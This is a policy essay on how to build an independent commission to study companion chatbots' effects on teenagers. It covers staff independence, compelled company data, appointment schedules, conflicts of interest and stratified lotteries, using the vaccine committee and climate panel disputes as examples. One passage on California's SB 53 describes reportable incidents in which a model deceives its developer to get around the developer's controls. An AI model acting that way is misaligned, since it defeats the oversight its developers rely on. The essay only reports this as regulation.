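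Private money can fill such gaps, but it can also raise suspicions about the donors' motives. Laurance Rockefeller led a successful commission on outdoor recreation from 1959 to 1962. A former staff member told Hagenstein that one of four reasons for its success was that the Rockefeller philanthropies helped it hire writers and pay for follow-up. Few people suspected those donors of a hidden agenda on recreation. Many of the foundations that could fund a commission on AI have firm views on the subject, and so do the companies. A ban on private gifts would be simplest.

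The commission's permanent staff, or secretariat, need as much protection as its budget. They decide which studies reach the members first and usually write the first draft, and members with other jobs may never check the work behind it. In 1986 Frederick Schauer rewrote the legal and analytical core of a staff draft in six weeks, but most commissions don't have a member who could do that. If the staff belong to a ministry that promotes the AI industry, or to a children's ministry that already has a bill before parliament, their next promotion depends on someone who wants a particular answer. A national statistics office or an academy of sciences would be a safer host. The commission should hire and dismiss the secretariat's director.

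The 1983 study shows that one body can fund the work while another runs it. The Food and Drug Administration, one of the regulators whose methods were in dispute, funded the study under a contract with the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's research council supplied the staff and had a second group review the report.

### Evidence that companies hold

Chatbot makers know who talks to their products, for how long and about what, but commissions often struggle to get this kind of evidence. Wright's *Investigating a Crisis* compares six US congressional commissions and counts weak powers to compel witnesses, tight budgets and tight deadlines among their limitations.

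New state laws will produce some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws also require companies to publish safety frameworks, according to a November 2026 summary in the trade publication The Paypers.

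Incident reports under SB 53 would be valuable to a commission on loss of control. They cover cases in which a model, outside of testing, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. They also cover loss of control that kills or injures someone. Such events are rare, and a commission would otherwise hear of them only if a company chose to disclose them.

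The chatbot commission would learn almost nothing from the reports. The rest of California's list concerns stolen or altered models that lead to death or injury, and "catastrophic" harm, which the statute reserves for events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A teenager's self-harm after months of conversation with a chatbot fits none of these categories. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's model may not count as a frontier developer. SB 243, California's separate law on companion chatbots, is more relevant. As signed in 2025, it requires operators to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services.

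Even perfect incident reports would leave the main question open because they count cases but not users. Suppose that two million teenagers use a chatbot and that one teenager in 1,000 goes to hospital for self-harm in an ordinary year. About 2,000 users will go to hospital that year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Reports of those 2,000 cases would look damning, but they wouldn't show whether the chatbot raised the risk until someone compared the rate among users with the rate among similar teenagers who don't use it.

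So the commission needs records that no incident law covers:

- how many minors use each product, how the company estimates their ages, and how long they spend on it;
- how often the company's own systems flag talk of self-harm, and what happens next;
- results of internal experiments, especially those in which the company randomly gave some users a new feature and withheld it from others;
- dates of important changes to the product, so that analysts know which version a study tested.

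The internal experiments may be the most useful item. If a company randomly assigned half its users to a chatbot that remembers past conversations, and recorded how much each group used it afterwards, it already has a better test of that feature than any survey. Companies will not volunteer unflattering results, so a commission that relied on voluntary disclosure would see only the evidence companies chose to share. The statute should let the commission demand specified records, with a court to enforce the demand and fines large enough to make companies comply.

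Companies would raise two fair objections, privacy and trade secrets. The conversations are children's, and some are about the worst moments of their lives. The commission can answer most of its questions by having approved analysts examine records without names on secure machines, and it could publish only totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

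A company that has to hand over its research may stop doing any. If internal studies of teenagers' well-being can end up in a public report, the legally safest course is not to run them. A power to demand documents therefore has to come with a duty to collect data. The law could require every large operator to collect a short, standard set of figures on its users under 18, in a form the commission designs, so that companies could not avoid scrutiny by doing no research.

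## Appointing, removing and replacing members

A neutral question can still get a predictable answer if one person chooses the commission's members. Dismissing members or leaving seats empty can change a commission as much as appointing members, so the rules have to cover appointment, removal and replacement.

### Who appoints

Letting one minister choose the members is quick, and voters know whom to blame for a bad panel, but it also makes appointment capture easiest. On a 15-member panel that decides by simple majority, the minister needs only eight like-minded members and can give the other seats to respected sceptics so that the panel looks open-minded. The selection process can also be very informal, as when Harold Lezar helped pick the 1986 pornography commission and then joined it.

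Congress split the power to appoint members of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president named the chair and congressional leaders named the other nine members, with five from each party, so no single official could pick a majority. But each appointer in such a system has reason to choose a dependable advocate, because the others probably will. A 15-member commission on chatbots could then have seven members convinced of harm, seven convinced of safety, and one with the deciding vote.

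Under US pesticide law, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation each nominate six people for a scientific panel, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picks its seven members from those 12. Scientific bodies can judge competence better than a minister's office, and they usually have less to gain from a particular answer. But they tend to nominate people like their own members. If most child psychiatrists already think chatbots are dangerous, a medical academy's list will lean that way even if no one intends it.

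An open call brings in people whom neither ministers nor academies know. The United Nations used one for its scientific panel on AI. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US government on vaccines, had a more elaborate version. As Oh, Barrett and colleagues describe in *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, staff emailed 30 partner organisations and other contacts every year and posted a public notice. A steering committee then read the applications and proposed two candidates for each vacancy. The process was slow, taking about two years. Open calls also attract the people who care most about a subject, and they don't bind the official who makes the final choice.

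When a legislature must confirm members, as the US Senate must for governors of the Federal Reserve, the appointer has to defend each choice in public. But confirmation favours candidates who have never written anything controversial, and a hostile majority can leave seats empty. It is also slow, which Tama gave as one reason why commissions created by Congress have less influence.

The methods work better together. An open call can find candidates, a selection panel can shortlist them, and several authorities can then choose members only from that shortlist. The safest way to fill the selection panel is for the statute to give its seats to whoever holds certain posts, such as head of the national statistics office, president of the academy of sciences and a senior judgeship.

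### Terms, removal and quorum

Fixed terms protect members only if nobody can end them early. Staggered terms, which expire in different years, stop one government from filling every seat at once. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and one of the seven terms ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in a four-year term, though early resignations often open more.

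If a commission has 15 members serving six-year terms and one minister fills five seats every two years, that minister appoints ten members in four years. Keeping the number below eight, which is a majority, would take something like ten-year terms with three seats falling vacant every two years. Ten years is a long time in a field where the product changes every few months, and many good candidates would decline. Dividing the appointments among several authorities allows shorter terms.

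Members who hope for a second term have a reason to please whoever grants it, especially near the end of the first, when a report may be due. Limiting members to a single six-year term removes that reason. The commission loses experienced people sooner, but if it reports every three years, each member still works on two reports.

The statute should list the grounds for removal: hiding a financial interest, repeated absence, serious misconduct or incapacity. A member's opinions and votes should never be grounds. A body other than the appointing authority should decide whether a ground applies, since the minister could otherwise treat one missed meeting as misconduct.

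The objection to this protection is that a newly elected government inherits its opponents' experts and can't remove them. The objection is weaker when the body only publishes findings. American drafters have less room than most to protect members from removal. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court treated the health secretary's power to remove members of a panel on preventive medicine as part of the supervision that the Constitution requires. That panel's recommendations determine what insurers must cover, so a commission whose findings have no legal force may be easier to protect, though a drafter could not count on it.

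A quorum is the number of members who must attend before a commission can act. If it is 12 of 15, four members can block a draft they dislike by staying away, and a minister can do the same by leaving four seats empty. If it is six, a small minority can act for the whole commission. Ten seems reasonable, provided a finding needs eight votes however many members attend. Otherwise six members at a meeting of ten could adopt a finding that the full commission would reject.

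A quorum requirement also gives an official who dislikes a commission a reason not to fill vacancies. The statute can let outgoing members stay for up to six months until their successors arrive. After that, a different appointing authority should fill the seat from the existing shortlist.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 because advisory committees had multiplied and many worked inconsistently or out of public view. A committee must file a charter before it meets and renew it every two years. It must announce its meetings, open most of them to the public and make its records available. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints represented and the work the committee does, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. The Act does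 not define balance or set general rules on length of service or grounds for removal.

Judges have disagreed for decades about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In 1983 an anti-hunger group challenged President Reagan's survey of government costs because corporate executives dominated its leading committee. The federal appeals court in Washington found no violation because the committee's job was to apply private-sector management skills. The ruling made balance depend on a committee's function, which is sensible but gives great power to whoever defines that function.

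In 1989 the same court heard a challenge to a committee on bacteria in food. One of the three judges found the committee balanced, another found it unbalanced, and the third, Laurence Silberman, thought the balance requirement gave judges no standard to apply. The appeals court for the western states took a similar view in 2008, when public health groups sought places on trade advisory committees. It dismissed their claim because the law contained no standard for judging balance on those committees.

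Other appeals courts disagree with the one in San Francisco, so whether judges will review a committee's balance can depend on where the lawsuit is filed. The Fifth Circuit, based in New Orleans, held in 1999 that judges can review balance. The First Circuit, based in Boston, held the same in 2020 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, after the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. A court following that case asks whether the agency considered the effect on balance and gave a rational reason for its choice.

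### The Climate Working Group

In spring 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to review the science of climate change. All five had publicly questioned mainstream conclusions about the dangers of warming. They met without public notice or the charter that FACA requires.

The department published their report on 29 July 2025. It argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The same day, the EPA cited the group's work in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

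Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August. Wright dissolved the working group in early September, and the government argued that the case was moot. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young, of the federal court in Massachusetts, declared that the department had violated FACA, but he left the report in circulation.

By then the report had been public for six months. Within about five weeks of its release, more than 85 climate scientists had published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, but they could respond only after the report appeared. Open meetings would have let them object while the five were still writing, and a balanced panel would have included members who raised the same objections.

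### The vaccine committee

ACIP's votes affect people more directly, because its recommendations, once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts them, help decide which vaccines insurers and public programmes cover. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members, which put every seat under one official's control. He justified this as a response to industry capture, writing in a newspaper column that conflicts of interest plagued the committee and that it had become little more than a "rubber stamp" for vaccines.

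Kennedy announced eight replacements two days later, four more in September and two in January 2026. The new members voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. They also replaced the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with individual decisions between patients and clinicians. In December they voted eight to three to make a similar change to hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

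The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which were already suing over an earlier change to vaccine policy, added a challenge to the new committee. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Brian Murphy (2026) ruled on 16 March that they were likely to win. He compared the members' published credentials with ACIP's charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and found that six of the 15 members had no relevant expertise and three had too little. The remaining six included two members appointed late, whose qualifications he assumed.

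The speed of the process also counted against the government. ACIP's plan for achieving balance called for wide outreach and a review by its steering committee. Kennedy made his appointments without public notice and, even on a generous estimate, in less than four months. The government did not explain the change.

Murphy then suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. The judge refused to bar ACIP from meeting or to select individual members for removal, because balancing the committee is the agency's job. Murphy called it "a close call" whether the plaintiffs faced harm that later relief could not repair, a condition for acting before trial.

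The plaintiffs had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines, and that there had been undue influence. The court based its ruling on missing expertise and a skipped process, without resolving either claim. The complaint was mainly about capture by prior convictions, but the court could address that only indirectly, by examining the members' qualifications. A minister who chose 13 well-published vaccine specialists with the same settled view and followed the usual procedure would have been much harder to stop.

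The government appealed against the suspension of the 13 members, but not the suspension of their votes. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, Woodward and Zorn accept that courts can enforce fair balance, but argue that courts should do so by reviewing decisions that rely on a committee's advice. They argue that choosing and removing advisers is the job of the Secretary, who answers to an elected president. In their view, judges who assess each appointee's CV take over that job, and would have to search officials' private deliberations to do it properly.

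This argument has some force. A president elected partly on a promise to change health policy can reasonably want advisers willing to consider change. Murphy's evidence was also thin. It came mostly from short biographies on the committee's website, and the judge acknowledged that more evidence of expertise might exist. The stay also covered four members whom the ruling had not found unqualified.

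The government's practical objection is that a suspended committee can't do its work. It had asked the judge to suspend only as many members as balance required, but the stay left ACIP without a quorum. New appointments seemed likely to bring new litigation. Woodward and Zorn quote one of the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying in an interview that if more appointments followed, "you can rest assured that we will act".

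Oh and colleagues reply that the order leaves Kennedy free to appoint a balanced committee at any time. They add that if courts could review only written policies, an agency could use appointments to do what the 2020 ruling forbids it to do by directive. They also note that the government waited 45 days to appeal and another 43 to ask for a faster hearing, which is hard to reconcile with its warnings about the coming flu season.

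The replies show that Kennedy had a way out, but not that ACIP could use it quickly. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported from the 6 October hearing that the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law permitted or justified blocking the appointees. The appeal was undecided as of that hearing.

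### What a court can and cannot repair

The courts ruled too late to stop either panel from doing its work. The Climate Working Group had published its report and disbanded before the court ruled. ACIP's new members voted on three sets of vaccine recommendations in the nine months between the dismissals and the stay.

Timing was less damaging in the ACIP case because the committee's votes had legal effects, which a judge could suspend. A report that only states findings has no legal effects to suspend, and a later ruling that its authors were improperly chosen won't make readers forget it. The chatbot commission would have the same problem, since its mandate limits it to findings. The government's preferred remedy, reviewing the decisions that rely on a committee's advice, would help only if a regulator cited the report in a rule, not if newspapers, schools or parents relied on it.

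If a commission breaks the law, a court can at least require its report to carry a warning. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing, made up entirely of law enforcement officials, had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and later required any report it published to carry a notice of the violation. A statute could make such a notice automatic and require the government to display it wherever it hosts or cites the report.

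Courts are better at checking procedure than at measuring balance. A judge can quickly confirm whether an agency published a notice or filed a charter. To decide whether 15 people hold a fair range of opinions about chatbots, a judge needs a view of which opinions are reasonable, which is close to the question the commission exists to answer. Murphy could go further than most judges because ACIP's charter and balance plan specified the expertise members needed.

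However, the government that was breaking those documents also controlled them. The regulation that required balance plans lapsed in December 2025, halfway through the lawsuit, and a new ACIP charter appeared on the CDC's website in June 2026. For a chatbot commission, the legislature should put the required expertise, the open call and the shortlist in the statute itself, where a minister cannot rewrite them.

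### A schedule for fifteen seats

Suppose the statute creating the chatbot commission has the minister, a cross-party committee of the legislature and the national academies each fill five of the fifteen seats, choosing only from the selection panel's shortlist. The legislative committee needs a two-thirds vote, so the governing party can't normally act alone.

All 15 members start together. Five of them serve two years, five serve four and five serve six, and lots decide who gets which term, so that no authority can give its favourites the longest ones. Everyone appointed after that serves a single term of six years. Anyone who drew a two-year first term may apply for one full term. The rounds then run as follows:

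| Year of appointment | Minister | Legislative committee | Academies | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 and 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A government that lasts four years will normally see two rounds of appointments, in which its minister appoints three or four members in total. If its party also controlled two-thirds of the legislative committee, the minister and the committee together would appoint six or seven, still short of the eight votes a finding needs. If the minister made every appointment, the total under the same terms would be ten.

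The founding appointments are the weakest point, because the government that creates the commission takes part in filling all 15 seats at once. A minister and a friendly committee could choose ten of them. The two-thirds rule helps, as does appointing the first members before a crisis has hardened opinions. The legislature could also let the academies choose seven or eight founding members, though this would give the academies' preferences more weight for the first few years.

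Even under this schedule, seven new appointments could give a government a majority if some of the members it inherits already share its view. No appointment rule can stop a legislature that dislikes the commission's findings from repealing the statute. Repeal at least requires a public vote, whereas Kennedy needed only an announcement to replace ACIP's members.

Members will also die, resign or take jobs that disqualify them. The authority that appointed a departing member should choose the replacement, who serves only the rest of the term. This limit stops an official from persuading a member to resign early so that an ally can have a full six-year term. President Nixon made only one appointment to the 1970 pornography commission, to replace a departing member, and he chose Charles Keating, the commission's fiercest opponent.

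The statute should say what happens if a court suspends an appointment. In the ACIP case, none of the 17 dismissed experts returned, because the plaintiffs had not challenged the dismissals and had conceded that the Secretary could end members' service. The chatbot statute could bring back the previous holder of each suspended seat until a successor is lawfully appointed, so that the commission could keep working after a ruling against the minister.

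## Choosing the mix of members and handling their interests and opinions

A commission can follow every appointment rule and still have 15 like-minded members, so the selection panel also has to decide which skills and opinions to balance.

### Conflicts of interest and points of view

The US National Academies, which run hundreds of committees a year, distinguish members' interests from their opinions, as many other bodies do. The Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defines a conflict of interest as an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. The interest must be current, and it can belong to the candidate's spouse or employer. The rule applies whatever the candidate's character, because it exists to keep people out of compromising situations. No one with a relevant conflict may serve unless the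 Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it.

Under the policy, a strong point of view is a "bias" and does not ordinarily disqualify a candidate. The Academies may deliberately appoint people with opposing biases. But they exclude anyone who is "totally committed to a particular point of view" and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, or who could reasonably be seen as unwilling. A view can also become a conflict of interest when it comes with a duty, as it might for the current president of a professional society that holds the same fixed position. Nobody may sit on a committee whose main purpose is to review their own work.

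The Academies replaced this policy in 2021 but kept the distinction. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers their oversight boards, gives the example of a member who has published an opinion piece against further improvements in fuel efficiency. That member must tell colleagues about the piece before they discuss a study of fuel efficiency, but may still take part in the decision.

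Commissions should refuse people who won't consider contrary evidence, but few candidates will describe themselves that way. A selection panel could ask each candidate for the chatbot commission to name a result that would change their mind, and keep the answers on file in case some are bluffing. A campaigner might name a three-year study of 10,000 teenagers that finds no rise in depression. Someone who says that no study could ever clear these products, or that none could ever condemn them, shouldn't have a vote.

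The rules on financial conflicts also have gaps. POGO (2021), a watchdog group that monitors the US government, examined an Academies committee on whether drug companies sold cancer medicines in wastefully large vials. At least seven of its 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention, and two more had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. One of the seven worked as an expert witness for Merck, at $875 an hour, while on the committee. The committee advised Congress not to make companies refund the cost of the wasted drugs. POGO did not show that the ties produced this advice, but readers of the report could not consider whether they had, because the report left them out.

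### What financial ties do to votes

The best measurements of financial conflicts of interest come from the outside expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Members and voting consultants disclosed a financial conflict in 28% of their appearances, but conflicts kept members out of a meeting only about 1% of the time.

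In 76 of these meetings, the committee held a yes-or-no vote on a drug that the researchers could analyse. People with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting without one. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31 of 43 meetings, more favourable in eight and the same in four, but it would not have reversed the result of any vote. Exclusion can change the result when a vote is close, however. Lurie and colleagues also describe a 2005 meeting about three painkillers, where people who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, against 56% for people without conflicts. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

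Oddly, the effect in the 2001–2004 data came from people with ties to a drug's competitors, who were 20% more likely to support the drug. People with ties to the drug's own maker were no more likely to support it, though only 11 meetings provided data on this. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Compared with members without ties, those with ties only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had almost five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ detectably from members without ties.

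Suppose that a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for a drug. By these ratios, a member with an exclusive tie to the maker has a 69% chance, and a member who sits on the maker's advisory board has an 88% chance. On a panel of 15, replacing three members without ties with three who have exclusive ties would add about a quarter of a vote to the drug's expected total. Replacing them with three advisory board members would add a little under one vote. These effects matter when a vote is close, but they are much smaller than the effect of eight members who arrive with the same conviction.

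Neither study can separate the effect of money from the effect of belief. Companies have good reason to invite experts who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards, so a financial tie may partly reflect a prior conviction. The result for ties to competitors also fits this explanation, since general optimism about new drugs would lead an expert to favor the drug under review, but money from a rival would not.

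*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies of advisory committee reports. Reports with financial conflicts were 1.2 times as likely to favour the product, with a margin of error that just includes no effect. The paper found only one study of a non-financial interest. In that study, guideline panels that included radiologists were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening, but with only 12 guidelines, the true ratio could be anywhere from slightly below one to nearly five. So the effect of financial ties is modest and fairly well measured, but hardly anyone has measured how opinions affect real panels.

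Strict rules on members' financial interests can reduce conflicts without preventing accusations of them. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) found that the average share of members reporting a conflict at meetings of ACIP, the American vaccine committee, fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. still cited conflicts of interest as his reason for dismissing 17 members. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, only one of them had declared potential conflicts, and she had recused herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research.

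### People with no public position

The simplest way to limit the influence of prior convictions is to appoint only people who have never taken a public position on the question. Such members have no reputation to defend, and the research on biased reading suggests that people with moderate views judge studies more evenly. But people who have never taken a public position may still hold strong views, and the rule favours candidates who have avoided the subject.

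In 2013 the American Psychological Association set up a task force of seven academics, from fields such as child development, aggression and statistics, to review the evidence on violent video games. It left out the best-known opponents in the dispute, such as Craig Anderson, who had found that the games increase aggression, and Christopher Ferguson, who doubted it. That September about 230 scholars signed an open letter criticising the association's earlier statements on the subject as misleading.

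The task force reported in 2015 that playing violent games was associated with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy, and called playing them a risk factor. It found too few studies to judge any link with crime. Ferguson and other critics argued that the panel was not neutral because several members had already expressed concern about violent media. Its defenders could reply that its estimates were close to those of earlier reviews. In 2020 the association reaffirmed a small link with aggression such as yelling and pushing, but warned against blaming games for violence.

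The critics' charge does not show that the finding was wrong. Someone who studies aggression in children will have said something about its causes, which is far from total commitment. But no known sceptic sat on the panel, so nobody the sceptics trusted could tell them that their arguments had been heard fairly. Leaving out both sides reduced the credibility that the association was trying to gain.

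A more general objection is that excluding everyone with an opinion excludes the people who know most. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of the world's science academies, concedes in a policy statement that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that a panel may need one strong view to balance another.

How much expertise a commission loses by excluding people who have taken public positions depends on the subject. A commission on companion chatbots would lose some useful members, but the research is only a few years old, and an epidemiologist who has spent a career on adolescent depression could read most of the important studies in a few weeks. A commission on loss of control of AI would lose much of its expertise, because few people outside the field can judge whether a laboratory test of a model's behaviour means anything, and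 most people inside it have publicly stated how worried they are.

### Matched advocates

A government can instead appoint equal numbers of people from each side. Each side will then search for flaws in the other's evidence, and neither can claim its case went unheard. But members chosen as advocates have a reason to keep advocating, which again leaves the tie-breaking member to decide the finding.

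Courts offer some evidence on mixed panels. US federal appeals courts assign cases to three judges at random, so researchers can compare how a judge votes with different colleagues. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of ideology. In areas including affirmative action, sex discrimination and disability, they found evidence that party predicts votes, that sitting with two judges from the same party strengthens this tendency, and that sitting with two from the other party weakens it. So a single colleague from the other side can moderate a majority, and a judge alone among opponents tends to move towards them.

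The effect disappeared on abortion and the death penalty, where judges voted much the same way regardless of who else was on the panel. People hold unusually firm moral convictions on those subjects. A commission deciding whether chatbots are degrading might behave like the abortion panels, while one estimating changes in sleep might behave more like the panels on other subjects.

Judicial panels are an imperfect comparison, because judges have to apply the same statutes and precedents, and a dissenting judge can alert a higher court that the majority has ignored them. Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006), in *Studying Judges with Numbers*, stress that the law constrains judges even in hard cases. A commission has no similar constraint unless it adopts rules of evidence that its members accept as binding. The research suggests that a panel should include at least a few people from each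 side, but it does not show that a panel of only advocates would work well.

### Representatives of affected groups

Teenagers, parents, teachers and patients know things that researchers miss, such as why someone prefers to confide in a chatbot late at night. Including them on a commission can also make its report more acceptable to the people it concerns. FDA drug committees normally include a patient representative and a consumer representative.

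Members chosen to represent patients or consumers may not be independent of industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the donors included the maker of the drug under review. The representatives often didn't mention these affiliations at the meeting, and the FDA's disclosure form gives such ties little space. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes.

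A harder problem for the chatbot commission is deciding who represents young users. Parents whose child died after months of conversations with a chatbot have a strong claim to a seat, and so do lonely teenagers who say a chatbot helped them. Choosing between them would partly determine the commission's findings. Neither group's experience can establish how often chatbots harm or help young users, which is what the commission is mandated to find out.

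These groups would have more influence, and do less to predetermine the result, if the commission consulted them while choosing what to measure. They could point out, for instance, that a survey about loneliness ought to ask about friends as well as family. Similarly, the National Academies may want a committee member with an industrial or environmental perspective, but they appoint that person for their knowledge, not to represent an interest.

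### A lottery with strata

Under a lottery, a selection panel decides who is qualified, and members are then drawn at random from that group. Officials can't choose their friends, and lobbyists can't know in advance whom to cultivate. But a simple draw often produces an unbalanced commission.

Suppose that a large pool of qualified people divides evenly into those who expect chatbots to harm teenagers and those who doubt it. Drawing 15 members at random is then like tossing a coin 15 times. Of the 32,768 equally likely sequences of tosses, 4,944 give the believers ten or more seats and another 4,944 give the sceptics ten or more. One side therefore holds at least ten seats about 30% of the time, enough to pass any finding even if it loses two votes. A smaller pool reduces the risk only a little, to 23% with 30 people on each side.

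The remedy is to divide the pool into groups, or strata, and draw a fixed number from each. Two groups are not enough, because one side will always have at least eight of the 15 seats. If the pool has three equal groups, with undecided people in the middle, a simple random draw gives one of the committed groups a majority about 18% of the time. Drawing five members from each group prevents this. As the earlier arithmetic showed, one good study can decide the result in a commission with this mix.

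Equal strata can also misrepresent the science. Suppose nine in ten qualified people hold one view because the evidence supports it, and the other tenth get a third of the seats. A panel on climate change built this way could look much like Energy Secretary Chris Wright's working group with some dissenting colleagues added. But a draw that matches the field's mix of views would also reproduce its prejudices. If 70% of the pool shares a view, a simple draw gives that view a majority 95% of the time.

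A reasonable compromise is to require, say, three qualified candidates for every seat in a group. If a group has too few, its spare seats go to undecided candidates. All candidates must first pass the same test of competence, such as having designed or analysed relevant studies. On unsettled questions like the one about chatbots, all three groups should easily find enough candidates. On a settled question, the minority would get only the seats for which it had enough competent candidates.

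### Experts without a vote

A commission can also use committed experts without letting them decide. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes groups of scientists to judge how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. Under the rules in IARC (2019), an expert who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions and may help draft the section on how people come into contact with the substance. They can't chair a meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

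IARC assigns people to this role because of conflicts of interest, not their opinions. Its declaration form asks about public statements, but the agency looks for a diversity of scientific views among the full members, most of whom have published on the subject. It deals with their attachment to their own work study by study. Someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it leads the discussion.

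The chatbot commission could extend the role to people with strong commitments. An engineer from a companion company could explain how the product remembers past conversations and draft the description of it. A campaigner who has collected families' accounts could present them and answer questions. Specialists in research methods would then decide what the evidence showed. The commission would lose only the votes of these committed people, which answers much of the objection that it would lose those who know most.

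The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, objects that IARC relegates experts from outside academia to observer status, as if working for a company were itself a conflict of interest. The Council overlooks IARC's invited specialists, but it has a point about observers, whom IARC asks not to influence the meeting. A commission should guarantee people who know the products a chance to correct factual errors before it publishes.

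Experts without a vote can still have great influence, especially if they draft text, as Frederick Schauer's rewriting of the 1986 report showed. They should therefore draft only descriptions, and the commission should publish what they submit. Specialists in method are not neutral either. Someone who trusts only randomised trials will find that very little has been proved about chatbots, while someone who has spent a career tracing drug side effects from case reports will find more. The voting members should therefore differ in their methods as well as their views.

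### Filling the fifteen seats

Nobody seems to have tested these models against one another on the same question, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. For the chatbot commission, it would probably be best to fill the voting seats by stratified lottery and have committed experts and affected groups contribute without a vote.

The selection panel first asks every qualified candidate how likely it is that six months of regular companionship with a chatbot raises the yearly rate of depression among under-18s by at least one case per hundred users. Answers above 70% put a candidate in the group that expects harm, answers below 30% in the group that doubts it, and the rest in the middle. A question about one outcome won't capture everyone's whole opinion, but it is much clearer than asking whether people are "for" or "against" chatbots. Each seat then has both a skill and a view attached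 to it:

| Skill | Expects harm | Undecided | Doubts harm | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and study design | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Epidemiology of young people's health | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Child psychiatry and clinical psychology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Child development, including sleep and friendship | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-harm and suicide research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| How chatbots work and how to measure their use | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
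| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

It matters that each seat specifies both a skill and a view, because the two often go together. If all the clinicians expected harm and all the engineers doubted it, neither group could check the other's reasoning. The Animal Welfare Institute complains in *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* that 10 of the 13 people chosen for a panel on the future need for primates in research had used animals in their own work. The institute campaigns on the issue, but its count illustrates how choosing by expertise alone can fill a panel with people whose careers depend on one answer.

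The lottery draws three names for each seat, and the minister, the legislative committee or the academies choose one of them, depending on whose seat it is. Appointments stay split and someone is accountable for each choice, but no appointer can change the balance of skills or views. A replacement must have the same skill as the departing member and the view that member held on joining.

Candidates may call themselves undecided to get a seat in the middle group. The selection panel can compare their answers with what they have written and move anyone whose record plainly contradicts their answer. The panel should keep individual answers confidential and publish only the number of members in each group, because people who have announced a probability in public may find it harder to revise it.

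### A disclosure form

The form has to cover opinions as well as money. A framework that *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* recommends to readers of medical advice counts professional, intellectual and personal interests alongside financial ones, and includes those of a person's employer. For the chatbot commission, the form could look like this:

| What the candidate declares | Period | What follows |
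|---|---|---|
| Pay, fees, shares, options or research grants from a company that makes AI models or chatbots, including money that arrives through a consultancy, law firm or think tank | Current | No voting seat |
| The same income, if it has ended | Past ten years | Publication |
| The same interests held by a partner or dependent child | Current | No voting seat |
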